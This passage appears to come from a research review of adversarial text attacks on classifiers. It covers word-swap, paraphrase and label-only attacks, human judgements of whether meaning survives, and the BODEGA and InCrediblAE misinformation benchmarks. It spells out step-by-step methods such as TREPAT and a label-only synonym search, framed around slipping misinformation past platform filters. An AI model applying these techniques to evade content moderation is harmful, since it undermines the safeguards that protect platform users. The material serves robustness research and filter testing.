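Readers mislabelled some originals too, so not every wrong label on an altered text means that the attack reversed the opinion. Suppose that a share $s$ of the altered texts really did have the opposite sentiment, and that readers judged every text as accurately as they judged the originals. Then:

$$0.8878(1 - s) + 0.1122\,s = 0.7186$$

This gives $s = 0.22$ for all nine attacks together. The same calculation gives 0.43 for BAE and CLARE and 0.04 for TextFooler. The estimates are probably somewhat high, because readers found altered texts less clear and may have mislabelled some whose sentiment had not changed.

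BAE and CLARE choose words that fit the context, and their texts raised less suspicion than TextFooler's. But readers rated these texts lowest for preserving meaning and gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. This supports the earlier objection that a masked language model readily proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning.

TextFooler almost always kept the sentiment, as it also did when Mozes and colleagues compared it with human-written substitutions. But readers rated its preservation of meaning about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". Whether that is good enough depends on the task. Someone testing a sentiment classifier only needs the text to keep its opinion, but a phishing email must keep its instructions and a false news story its claim.

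Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the original label. This weakens the main argument for word-level attacks, that small edits preserve meaning. Changing more words did make texts less clear and more suspicious to readers. The study sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, so an attack's usual output could do better or worse than the study's averages.

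### Whether readers suspect an alteration

Readers judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. In the altered texts they identified correctly, they picked out 45.28% of the changed words. If those texts had about as many changed words as the rest, the readers found roughly 27% of all the changed words. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told them how many words to look for, they found 52.38%.

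In Morris and colleagues' study, workers judged 57% of the short film reviews that TextFooler had changed, and 18.6% of the originals, to be altered, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%. TFAdjusted's stricter rules made the changes more faithful and also harder to notice, reducing the workers' accuracy to 58.8%.

Participants in both studies knew that some texts were altered. Ordinary readers aren't warned, and few of the texts they see come from an attack. If one post in a hundred were altered and readers reacted as they did in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, only about 3% of the posts they suspected would really be altered. Suspicion could still make a reader ignore a message, but readers' suspicions would be a poor way for a platform to find attacks.

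Grammatical errors are an obvious clue that a text has been altered. Across 3,115 altered texts, the grammar checker used by Morris and colleagues found 123 errors like "want to knew", compared with two in the originals. But Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors do not explain readers' suspicion. Their questionnaire asked whether a text *respected* the rules of grammar, yet the paper treats "yes" as reporting an error. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts for which they had answered "yes" and 73.0% of those for which they had answered "no". If the answers refer to the question as the questionnaire worded it, readers suspected ungrammatical texts much more often, and the conclusion is backwards. Such a mix-up would also explain why CLARE has the highest rate of errors (53.8%) when readers see its texts alone but the lowest rate of added errors (16.4%) when they also see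 the originals.

Readers judged altered texts much less harshly on a graded scale. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras collected 3,715 ratings of short film reviews, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer changed it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Originals averaged 2.05 and altered texts 2.42. Texts altered by BAE were rated the most suspicious, averaging 2.68. Those altered by TextFooler averaged 2.24, and their difference from the originals fell just short of statistical significance.

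If ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. Tonni and colleagues point out that counting every rating above 1 raises the first figure to 71%, closer to the 60% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But it also raises the figure for originals to 61%, far above the 21% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. The gap between altered and original texts is only about ten percentage points under either rule, compared with 38 or 39 points in the two earlier studies.

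It is unclear why the results differ. The earlier studies required a yes-or-no answer, while Tonni and colleagues let people express doubt, and three judges gave the same rating to only 43 of 315 texts. In a smaller survey, telling judges that most of the texts were altered raised the average rating from 2.35 to 2.60, but the originals remained the least suspicious and BAE's texts the most.

### Altered names and word forms

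An altered text may seem natural to a reader who sees it alone, even if the changes are obvious next to the original. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reports a study in which people saw TextFooler's output beside the originals, with the changed words in colour, and rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). They rated only 17.08% of 603 film-review pairs and 9.77% of about 1,800 pairs from the review site Trustpilot as very close. On the film reviews, 42% of pairs received a 1 or 2 for closeness, while 69% of the same altered texts had received low suspicion ratings of 1 or 2.

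Tonni and colleagues looked at three kinds of odd change in the Trustpilot reviews. Some altered names. For example, cables imported "from the us and china" became yarn "from the us and porcelain", a pair that judges rated 5. Others used the wrong form of a word, such as "a technician salesperson" for "a technical salesperson". A few introduced foreign words, so "my next full years bill" became "my next holistic aged lois", where *lois* is French for "laws".

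The Trustpilot classifier under attack predicted the reviewer's gender. In the review with the technician, the attack also changed the closing "cheers mike" to "cheers michaela". If Mike was the reviewer signing off, this altered some of the best evidence for the correct label.

Pairs with altered names had an average rating of 3.12, compared with 2.82 for all Trustpilot pairs. Name changes were the only kind with a statistically significant effect. The three kinds of change together explained about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so most of what readers disliked had other causes.

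Tonni and colleagues then added rules to TextFooler that protect the names of people, places and organisations, require a suitable word form and reject words that a language detector does not recognise as English. They applied the new version to 449 Trustpilot reviews whose altered texts had been rated 4 or 5. Judges gave better ratings to 247 of the new texts, or 55%. In one printed example, the new version left "technical" and "mike" unchanged, but the customer spoke to "a technical marchand cheerfulness mike". The language rule had failed to reject *marchand*, which is French for "merchant".

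The improvement is hard to interpret because the team selected the texts with the worst ratings, and most of these had been rated by only one judge. Some of those judges had probably been unusually harsh, so a second round of ratings would have looked better on average even without the new rules. The team did not have the old texts rated again for comparison. The reported average for all the Trustpilot pairs improved from 2.82 to 2.54, but it counts the new version of a text only where that version scored better than the old one, so it could not have got worse.

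### Whether automatic scores measure meaning

An attack can't ask readers about every candidate, so it relies on automatic scores. A simple test is to compare a small edit that reverses a sentence with a faithful rewrite:

- **Original:** "Nobody who loves good acting should miss this film."
- **One-word reversal:** "Everybody who loves good acting should miss this film."
- **Faithful rewrite:** "If you enjoy fine performances, go and see this film."

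ROUGE-1 scores two texts by the words they share. The reversal shares eight of its nine words with the original and scores 0.89, while the rewrite shares only "this film" and scores 0.21. ROUGE-1 therefore ranks the two versions in the wrong order for similarity of meaning.

BERTScore can recognise that "enjoy" is close to "loves", but it still favours the reversal. Suppose that the unchanged words match their counterparts perfectly and the changed word's best match has a similarity of $s$. For a text of $n$ words, treating each word as one token, the score is about:

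$$F \approx 1 - \frac{1 - s}{n}$$

Even if $s$ is only 0.5, the nine-word reversal scores 0.94. The rewrite can equal that only if the average similarity between its words and their matches is 0.94, even though most of the words are different. In a 133-word review, the same one-word change would score 0.996. The real figures would be a little lower, because changing one word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours.

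Published scores also show that BERTScore can miss differences that readers notice. In their study of suspicion, Tonni and colleagues report almost identical average BERTScores for BAE (0.984) and TextFooler (0.986), although the readers surveyed by Dyrmishi and colleagues found BAE's texts much less faithful. On BLEURT, the score that BODEGA uses, BAE scored 0.159 and TextFooler 0.448, which matches the readers' order. This supports BODEGA's choice, although the two studies used different texts. However, BLEURT handles misspellings poorly. Its lowest score, 0.126, went to an attack that only adds typing errors, even though readers can usually work out a misspelled word. Both scores correlated only weakly with the suspicion ratings (−0.09 for BERTScore and −0.14 for BLEURT).

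The formula also suggests why the word threshold mattered most in Morris and colleagues' tests. That threshold applies only to the similarity between a word and its replacement, so the unchanged words cannot raise the score of a bad substitution. A rewriting attack has no such word pairs and has to rely on scores for whole sentences. Morris and colleagues chose their sentence threshold of 0.98 by having people rate word swaps, and it would probably reject many faithful paraphrases.

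A rewrite with a BERTScore of about 0.85 might be a good paraphrase of the original, or it might merely belong to the same genre. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated peer review, compared human-written reviews of scientific papers. The average BERTScore was 0.840 for two reviews of the same paper and 0.847 for two reviews of different papers. ROUGE-1 did separate the two groups, averaging 0.41 for the same paper and 0.22 for different papers. Reviewers use much the same language whatever the paper, which may be enough to produce a BERTScore of about 0.85.

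Lin and colleagues also attacked four language models that scored papers on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. They counted an attack as successful if the total score rose by at least one point. TextFooler succeeded on 85% to 92% of papers with 47 to 58 queries. StyleAdv, the style-transfer attack, succeeded about as often (82% to 92%) with roughly half the queries (25 to 32). Such scores can vary between runs, though, so an attacker who keeps the best of several dozen scores may see a one-point rise without having found an effective change. These success rates also can't be compared directly with those for flipping a classifier's label.

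### Too few readers have judged rewrites

The human studies by Morris, Dyrmishi, Tonni and their colleagues tested attacks that replace words and one that introduces typing errors. Readers often rejected the word-level attacks, which undermines the claim that small edits preserve meaning. The studies do not show whether rewriting does better, because readers judged no paraphrases or style transfers. All the texts were English reviews, and Dyrmishi and colleagues limited theirs to 50 words.

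Most of the available evidence on rewriting comes from small checks by each attack's developers. Of those already described, only Roth and colleagues' blind check of 41 financial news items compared rewriting with a word-level attack, and their fine-tuned paraphraser did only slightly better. Tonni and colleagues cite a 2022 phrase-rewriting attack whose raters found its output less grammatical than human writing and about as good as CLARE's. CLARE is a weak standard because it did poorly with the readers in the 2023 survey.

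A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same originals and show readers the successful texts without saying which attack produced them. Readers would need to judge the label and the meaning separately, since TextFooler did well on the label and poorly on the meaning. The study would also need paraphrases not selected for fooling a classifier. Without them, researchers could not tell whether a bad rewrite came from the paraphraser or from the search for texts that flip the label.

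## Which approach succeeds when only a few queries are allowed?

The developers of most word-level attacks could query the victim model as often as they liked, but a propagandist trying to get a post past a platform's filter has far fewer attempts. The most direct comparison of word replacement and rewriting under a tight query limit uses BODEGA, the benchmark whose score multiplies the flip by the similarity of meaning and of spelling. It has four tasks:

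- *Propaganda:* does a sentence from a news article use a propaganda technique, such as name-calling or flag-waving?
- *Fact-checking:* does a passage from Wikipedia support or refute a one-sentence claim?
- *Rumours:* does a Twitter thread start with a post from an unreliable source?
- *News:* does an article come from a hyperpartisan outlet?

The attacker may change anything the classifier reads. This is realistic for a news article, which the attacker wrote, but in fact-checking and rumour detection it can mean editing Wikipedia or other people's replies. Przybyła and colleagues point out that attackers can vandalise Wikipedia and post replies from anonymous accounts. Both take more work than rewording one's own post.

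### Larger victims were not reliably safer

BODEGA's first tests ran eight attacks, with no query limit, against four victims: BiLSTM (a small recurrent network), BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, a family of language models from Google. The table gives the highest BODEGA score any attack reached in attempts to pass off non-credible texts as credible, so a lower score means a safer victim.

| Victim | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | News |
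|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The larger Gemma classified unaltered texts more accurately than BERT on three of the four tasks, yet the best attack on fact-checking scored 27% higher against it. On news, it was by far the hardest model to attack. The comparison also depends on which texts the attacker tries to flip. When the attacks targeted both credible and non-credible sentences, the best attack score on propaganda was lower against the larger Gemma (0.44) than against BERT (0.50). Przybyła and colleagues also fine-tuned the Gemma models with a method that needs less computation and reduced their numerical precision, so size was not the only difference. A platform can't assume from these results that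 a bigger classifier will be either harder or easier to fool.

The only rewriting attack among the eight was SCPN, the syntax-controlled paraphraser from 2018. It used about 12 queries per text and flipped the label on 82% of news articles, but its rewrites were useless because they kept so little of the originals, with an average similarity of 0.09 for meaning and 0.02 for characters. The low character similarity suggests that they were far shorter than the articles. BERT-Attack, which swaps words for suggestions from BERT, worked better and scored 0.56 on news, but it needed 910 queries per article, more than most attackers could make.

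### The winners of the 2024 contest rarely kept the meaning

Six teams tried to improve on these results in InCrediblAE, a contest that Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. The organisers added a fifth task, on COVID-19 misinformation, and a RoBERTa classifier trained to resist BERT-Attack. They again set no query limit. OpenFact won with an average BODEGA score of 0.75, followed by TextTrojaners with 0.71. SINAI came last with 0.35, below plain BERT-Attack's 0.43.

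The organisers then had people judge 100 successful examples from each team, all from the fact-checking task with RoBERTa as the victim model. Two judges assessed each pair of texts, and a third settled disagreements. The table's last column is the share of texts whose classification flipped, multiplied by the share of those flips that kept the meaning.

| Team | What it changed | BODEGA score | Meaning score (BLEURT) | Flipped | Judged to keep the meaning | Flipped and kept |
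|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | words | 0.80 | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | letters and spaces | 0.71 | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 0.66 | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | letters and words | 0.51 | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | letters | 0.44 | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores did worst with the judges. SINAI replaced letters with near-identical characters, such as "l" with "1", and the judges nearly always accepted the result. The judges agreed with each other only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their disagreement can't explain a gap between 11% and 99%.

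Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), the winning team, report similar problems in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*. They combined several word-level attacks, trying another when one failed, and used CLARE for fact-checking. In a sample of changes they inspected, about half introduced false information, such as turning a professional athlete into a "professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, and only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. One reversal changed the claim that *Grease* did not have a soundtrack to say that it did. Evidence that refutes the original claim supports the new one, so the classifier should change its answer.

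BODEGA's similarity calculation helps to hide such errors because, in fact-checking, it scores the evidence and the claim separately and averages the results. If the evidence is unchanged, it scores 1, so a claim that scores only 0.64 still gives an average of 0.82, the same as OpenFact's.

Fact-checking is the hardest test of fidelity, because one wrong date can make a claim false. Przybyła and colleagues had earlier inspected the 20 highest-scoring BERT-Attack examples from each BODEGA task. They found large changes of meaning in five of the fact-checking examples and eight of the rumours, but in only one news article and none of the propaganda sentences. These were the attack's best results, so its typical output was probably worse. For fact-checking at least, a high BODEGA score is weak evidence that an example kept its original meaning.

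Of the contest winners, TextTrojaners averaged 15,458 queries per rumour thread against RoBERTa, and OpenFact did not report its query counts. On fact-checking with the same victim, SINAI averaged 43 queries and TurQUaz 91.

### How TREPAT turns rewrites into small edits

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) designed TREPAT to need fewer queries and preserve more of the meaning. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, they normally allow 50 queries per text, citing estimates that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. TurQUaz had already asked language models to paraphrase texts in the contest, but this worked less well than its character changes. TREPAT treats the paraphrases as a source of smaller edits:

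1. *Split the text.* TREPAT divides it into sentences, and divides long sentences at punctuation such as commas and dashes if each piece has at least 60 characters. In early trials, language models often left things out when they rephrased long passages and lost the meaning of very short ones.
2. *Rephrase each part.* A language model writes five versions of every part, with an instruction to keep changes to a minimum.
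3. *Break the rephrasings into edits.* An edit-distance algorithm lines up each version with the original and picks out the stretches that differ. TREPAT discards edits that only add or only delete words, and those that replace more than two thirds of a part or one third of the whole text.
4. *Apply the edits by beam search.* TREPAT tries edits on the original text and submits each result to the victim. It keeps the five versions that most lower the score for the original label, adds further edits to those, and stops when the label flips. If it runs out of edits, the language model rephrases the best version found so far.

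In one of the paper's examples, the language model rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." It changed "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". BERT-Attack replaces one word at a time, so it could not have made the first two changes.

Suppose the victim gives the original sentence a score of 0.90 for "propaganda" (all scores here are invented). Alone, "surge in" lowers it to 0.84, "unease" to 0.80 and "has caused" to 0.71. The search then combines edits, and using both "has caused" and "unease" lowers the score to 0.46, which flips the label. If this is the first combination tried, the attack has used five queries, including one for the original, and "rise of" is unchanged.

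Przybyła and colleagues call the version with all four steps TREPAT-full. They also tested TREPAT-simple, which skips steps 3 and 4 and submits each rephrased part as the language model wrote it. For the food-prices sentence, TREPAT-simple would make all three changes in a single query.

The choice of language model made little difference. Of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest scored highest on rumours and news, so an attacker could run TREPAT on modest hardware. Przybyła and colleagues chose the 7-billion-parameter OLMo because its developers had published how they built it. Requests for a more informal style worked best on news, propaganda and fact-checking, and requests for a more formal one on tweets. This fits the argument for style transfer, since the most effective requests moved each kind of text away from its usual style.

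The limit of 50 queries excludes those used to choose the model and prompt. The team tried twelve combinations on 400 texts per task against all four victims, which could have taken up to 3.8 million queries. An attacker could skip most of this testing, because the chosen prompts improved the BODEGA score by only 7% to 25% over a plain request to rephrase.

### Results with 50 queries

Against BERT victims, the attacks achieved the following BODEGA scores, with the share of texts flipped in brackets:

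| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random words | TREPAT-simple | TREPAT-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 0.2307 (35%) | 0.2260 (35%) | 0.1560 (56%) | 0.2307 (39%) |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 0.2289 (31%) | 0.1216 (17%) | 0.3783 (64%) | 0.3348 (44%) |
| Rumours | 320 | 0.0271 (5%) | 0.0292 (6%) | 0.0987 (17%) | 0.1176 (14%) |
| News | 709 | 0 (0%) | 0.0732 (11%) | 0.2646 (30%) | 0.1719 (19%) |

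BERT-Attack did as well as TREPAT-full on single sentences but did not change the classifier's label for any news article. It fails on long texts because it first uses one query per word to rank the words. With a limit of 50 queries, this leaves about 25 for trying replacements in an average propaganda sentence and 8 in an average fact-checking text. For an average news article, BERT-Attack would exceed the limit by 660 queries before testing its first replacement. TREPAT doesn't rank words, so it can change the label as early as its second query. It can also change several words at once, which gives each query a better chance against a classifier that draws on hundreds of words.

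The version of BERT-Attack that chooses words at random helps separate these two advantages. Przybyła and colleagues created it so that a word-level attack could start testing replacements immediately, without first ranking the words. On news, where texts are long, dropping the ranking raised success from 0% to 11%, still well below TREPAT-simple's 30%. On fact-checking, where texts are short and the ranking usually fits within the query budget, dropping it cut success from 31% to 17%.

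Long texts are also a problem for TREPAT-full. If an article has 30 sentences and each yields 15 different edits, there are 450 single edits to try, and 50 queries cover only a ninth of them. TREPAT-simple would have at most 150 rephrased sentences to try, each combining several edits. This probably explains why TREPAT-simple did better on news.

In this test, TREPAT-simple's successful rewrites of news articles changed very little of the text. Their average character similarity to the originals was 0.98, compared with 0.46 for propaganda sentences.

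TREPAT's trade-off between flipping labels and preserving meaning is also clearest on short sentences. On propaganda, TREPAT-simple flipped 56% of cases with an average meaning score of 0.54, while TREPAT-full flipped 39% with a score of 0.71. The BODEGA score favours TREPAT-full partly because its character factor penalises changes of spelling. Without that factor, TREPAT-simple would score 0.30, TREPAT-full 0.28 and BERT-Attack 0.25. The tie at 0.2307 therefore depends on scoring a paraphrase below a word swap that preserves meaning equally well. However, a meaning score of 0.54 for a single sentence leaves plenty of room for a change in meaning, so TREPAT-simple's lead without the character factor is only weak evidence in its favour.

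The other three victims gave similar results. Across all 16 combinations of task and victim, one of the TREPAT versions had the best score in 14 and tied for best in one. The exception was propaganda with the larger Gemma, where BERT-Attack scored 0.25 and TREPAT-full 0.24.

TREPAT-simple's lead on news articles with the smaller Gemma as the victim depends on a meaning score that is hard to explain. The random-word version of BERT-Attack flipped 28% of articles and TREPAT-simple only 23%, but TREPAT-simple had the higher BODEGA score (0.20 compared with 0.19) because its meaning score was 0.91 and BERT-Attack's was 0.67. BERT-Attack changed only about 0.4% of the characters, or roughly 15 in an average article, which is enough for two or three words. If those words fell in three of 30 sentences and the other sentences scored 1, the average would be at least 0.90. The attack software may have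 lowered the score by altering capital letters or spacing. With a meaning score of 0.90, BERT-Attack would have had the higher BODEGA score, at about 0.25. The same correction would not change the result with BERT as the victim, where TREPAT-simple flipped nearly three times as many articles.

### Allowing between 10 and 250 queries

Przybyła and colleagues repeated the comparison with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging the scores over all tasks and victims. Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the word-level attacks from 10 to 100 queries. At 250, methods designed for unlimited queries began to show their advantage, especially BeamAttack, the word-level method that TextTrojaners had used in the contest. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) again tested it on BODEGA's data.

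The averages combine short and long texts, so the number of queries at which word replacement catches up should differ between tasks. BERT-Attack had already caught up on propaganda sentences at 50 queries, but with a limit of 250 it would run out of queries before it had ranked all the words in an average rumour thread.

A limit of 50 queries per text is also high if a platform accepts only 10 to 100 posts a day, because the attacker could use up a day's allowance on one message. An attacker who has several accounts, or who can wait, could make more attempts.

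### Which version do readers prefer?

Because automatic scores had matched human judgement so poorly in the contest, Przybyła and colleagues had two linguists compare 350 pairs of successful examples. Each pair consisted of one text from TREPAT and one from the best word-level attack for that task and victim. The linguists saw both beside the original, without knowing which attack had produced which, and chose the one that better preserved the meaning and the one that read more naturally. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Where they made a choice, they preferred TREPAT this often:

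| Task | Pairs | For meaning | For naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| News | 44 | 75% | 59% |

The linguists judged a quarter of the texts independently. When both made a clear choice, they agreed on meaning 75% of the time and on naturalness 63% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so their agreement on naturalness was only a little better than chance. The preference for TREPAT on meaning is more reliable, although the highest figure comes from just 44 pairs.

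Fact-checking shows how the two preferences can conflict. One claim described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as an American film from 1986. TREPAT changed this to "an american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but still correct. BERT-Attack's version reads well, but it changed the year to 1987, making the claim wrong. For someone spreading a false claim, TREPAT's kind of edit has the advantage of preserving the claim.

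Readers may prefer one text to another even when neither is faithful to the original. InCrediblAE and the earlier reader studies suggest that it is easy to preserve meaning better than word-level attacks do. In one pair, the original said that Sleipnir, a horse in Norse myth, has eight legs. BERT-Attack changed this to six legs, and TREPAT changed it to "eight hooves!" TREPAT's version is closer, but a strict reader might reject both. Przybyła and colleagues also do not say whether the linguists saw texts from TREPAT-simple or TREPAT-full. This matters because TREPAT-simple flipped more labels in most of the tests, while TREPAT-full had higher meaning scores.

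### How far the result carries

The attacks compared with TREPAT were not designed for a limit of 50 queries. Przybyła and colleagues adapted BERT-Attack by removing its ranking step, but they found no equally obvious change for BeamAttack. They reduced its settings to the lowest values its developers had considered, and it still ran out of queries. A word-level attack that ranked sentences first, and then only the words in the most important one, would need far fewer queries on a news article. The comparison also left out attacks that change characters, although two of these had averaged fewer than 100 queries per fact-checking text in the contest and had done well with human judges. For long texts and low query limits, the results support rewriting over the word-level attacks available in 2024, but they don't show that it is the best choice for an attacker with 50 queries.

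The language models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which sound out of place in the kind of angry post that misinformation filters have to classify. TREPAT's own filters removed most of these edits, which left the attacker with fewer to try.

A bigger obstacle outside the laboratory is that TREPAT needs the victim model's score to decide which edits to keep, and a platform usually shows users only whether it accepted their post. Przybyła and colleagues deliberately kept this requirement so that companies could test their own filters with TREPAT but outsiders could not use it directly against those filters.

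## Replacing words when the classifier returns only a label

Without the victim model's scores, an attacker can no longer rank words by deleting them, or tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. A version that lowers the score for "spam" from 0.99 to 0.51 gets the same label as one that leaves the score unchanged.

A label from a two-class victim carries at most one bit of information, and much less if the attacker can guess it in advance. If a query has a probability $p$ of returning the other label, its average information in bits is:

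$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1 - p)\log_2(1 - p)$$

If swapping one word flips the label 5% of the time, each such query yields 0.29 bits on average. A query that is equally likely to flip the label or leave it unchanged yields a full bit. The most informative texts are therefore those near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label. To get there, most label-only attacks change more of the text than necessary to flip the label, then work back towards the original.

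### Working back from a damaged sentence

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, introduced the three-step procedure that later attacks adapted. It looks for the altered text $X^*$ that solves:

$$\max_{X^*}\ \mathrm{Sim}(X, X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(X^*) \neq F(X)$$

The attacker uses the victim model's label only to check whether a version is allowed. They measure similarity on their own machine, so comparing two allowed versions requires no queries.

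Suppose a classifier labels this ten-word review positive: "This gentle film has a clever script and fine acting." With invented answers from the victim, an attack could go as follows:

1. *Swap words until the label flips.* The attacker replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms. Changing "film" to "movie" leaves the label positive, and so does also changing "clever" to "crafty". When "fine" becomes "decent" as well, the label turns negative.
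2. *Restore original words.* The attacker puts each original word back in turn. With "film" restored, the label stays negative, so "film" can stay. Restoring "clever" or "fine" turns the label positive again, so the attacker keeps both of those replacements.
3. *Find closer synonyms.* In place of "crafty", "ingenious" turns the label positive, but "smart" keeps it negative and is closer to "clever". In place of "decent", both "good" and "nice" turn the label positive.

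The result is "This gentle film has a smart script and decent acting." The attack changed two words and used eleven queries, including one for the original. A score-based attack would have used eleven queries just to rank the ten words. But this comparison makes the label-only attack look more efficient than it is, because a real search has up to 50 synonyms to try for each word.

### How the searches differ

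The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues first replaces at most 30% of the words, then uses a genetic algorithm for the third step. The algorithm keeps a population of up to 30 altered texts and builds new ones by picking each word at random from one of two parents. In each new text, it then takes one changed word and tries the original word in its place, then each synonym. With 50 synonyms per word, a full generation could take about 1,500 queries.

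The genetic attack by Maheshwary and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 7.4% and changed 10.7% of the words. TextFooler, which had the victim's scores, cut accuracy only to 11.5% and changed 16.7% of the words. Losing the scores evidently doesn't have to reduce success. But the comparison is uneven, because TextFooler rejects texts below a minimum similarity, while the genetic attack only rejects texts with more than 25% of their words changed. Maheshwary and colleagues also report no query counts, although the lack of scores should hurt an attack most in the number of queries it needs.

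TextHoaxer, which Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *Text Hoaxer*, designed for tight query limits, keeps a single altered text $x'$ instead of a population. It represents the changes as a matrix whose $i$-th row is the difference between the vectors of the new word and the original word at position $i$. The attack nudges every row in a random direction $u_i$, converts the shifted vectors into the nearest synonyms, and obtains a new text $v$ that still flips the label. It then estimates which way to move each row:

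$$g_i = \frac{\mathrm{Sim}(x, v) - \mathrm{Sim}(x, x')}{\beta}\,u_i$$

The constant $\beta$ is the size of the nudge. If the nudge made the text more similar to the original, the attack moves further in that direction. Otherwise, it moves the opposite way. Penalties discourage changing many words or greatly changing the meaning of any one word. This resembles a gradient attack, but it estimates the gradient of the similarity score, and the attacker still cannot see how the victim's confidence is changing.

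Of two later attacks from one team, *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) drops this estimate and *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes it for one word at a time. For a changed word, SSPAttack tries five random synonyms and chooses the best allowed one as an "anchor". It then considers only synonyms closer to the anchor than to the original word, and takes the first allowed one in order of similarity to the original. HQA-Attack also starts from five random synonyms, but it samples five neighbours of the best one to estimate which direction raises similarity. After each restoration, HQA-Attack also chooses again which word to restore next, whereas the genetic attack fixes the order in advance.

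The two papers tested their attacks on the same collection of short film reviews, with BERT as the victim. HQA-Attack's test allowed 1,000 queries per text, while the main SSPAttack comparison states no limit, so the results belong in separate columns:

| Attack | Similarity (limit of 1,000) | Words changed (limit of 1,000) | Similarity (no stated limit) | Words changed (no stated limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
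| Genetic attack | 0.625 | 14.5% | 0.646 | 13.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.673 | 11.9% | 0.671 | 11.9% |
| LeapAttack, another gradient-based attack | 0.616 | 14.6% | – | – |
| HQA-Attack | 0.742 | 11.1% | – | – |
| SSPAttack | – | – | 0.735 | 10.6% |

All five attacks cut BERT's accuracy from 85.0% to 1.0%, a success rate of 98.8%. The rates are identical because every attack began from the same random replacements, which had already flipped the labels. A high success rate therefore does not measure the quality of the search. Against a small convolutional network, the random replacements alone changed 39% of the words and left a similarity of just 0.18 to the original text.

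The query limit probably affects which attack looks best. On AG News, TextHoaxer beat the genetic attack on similarity with 1,000 queries (0.632 to 0.605), but the genetic attack won in the SSPAttack comparison (0.687 to 0.639). A genetic search needs many queries before its population starts to improve, so the genetic attack may have had more queries in the SSPAttack comparison.

Much of the third step's complexity appears to be unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues attacked the convolutional network and replaced HQA-Attack's directed search with a random choice among the allowed synonyms, similarity on short film reviews fell only from 0.751 to 0.742. TextHoaxer scored 0.686 against the same network. The directed search helped more on AG News, where it raised similarity from 0.793 to 0.827.

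### What the altered texts are like

The gains in similarity are hard for readers to see. Ye and colleagues asked people to rank six attacks' versions of 20 texts by similarity to the originals. TextHoaxer and the genetic attack tied for first with an average rank of 3.39, and the worst attack averaged 3.67. In a larger test of HQA-Attack, ten volunteers labelled 50 short film reviews. They gave the correct label to 94.2% of the originals, 87.4% of HQA-Attack's versions and 82.6% of the genetic attack's. With the correction applied earlier to the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the estimated share of texts whose sentiment had really reversed is about 8% for HQA-Attack and 13% for the genetic attack.

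Some examples are excellent, such as the genetic attack's change from "Highly watchable stuff" to "Exceedingly watchable stuff", which flipped BERT's prediction from positive to negative. Others are much worse. TextHoaxer changed a question about writing 13 as a fraction into one about writing it as a percentage. SSPAttack replaced "characters" with "distinctive", which left a film review with the phrase "cardboard distinctive and performers". Attacks that start from random synonyms still have the problems that readers found in score-based word swaps.

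HQA-Attack and SSPAttack were also tested against sentiment services from Google and Alibaba, on 100 reviews each. With 350 queries per review, HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 0.818 on Google's service, compared with 0.761 for TextHoaxer. In the SSPAttack test, TextHoaxer had 750 queries on the same service but reached only 0.748. More queries should have helped, so chance differences between the samples or the random starts probably account for at least 0.01 or so of similarity. HQA-Attack's lead in similarity is larger than that, but its advantage in words changed (7.12% versus 7.18%) is too small to be meaningful.

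Paying for queries is a small obstacle when attacking a single text. In 2020, Zang and colleagues paid a commercial service about $0.20 per 100 queries and waited about a second for each answer. At that rate, 1,000 queries cost about $2 and take about 17 minutes. Query limits are a larger obstacle, since only about a quarter of the systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey allow 1,000 queries.

### Borrowing scores from another model

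A surrogate model can supply some of the missing information. The attacker can attack the surrogate and submit only the finished text to the victim, which takes a single query but works only if the two models make the same mistakes.

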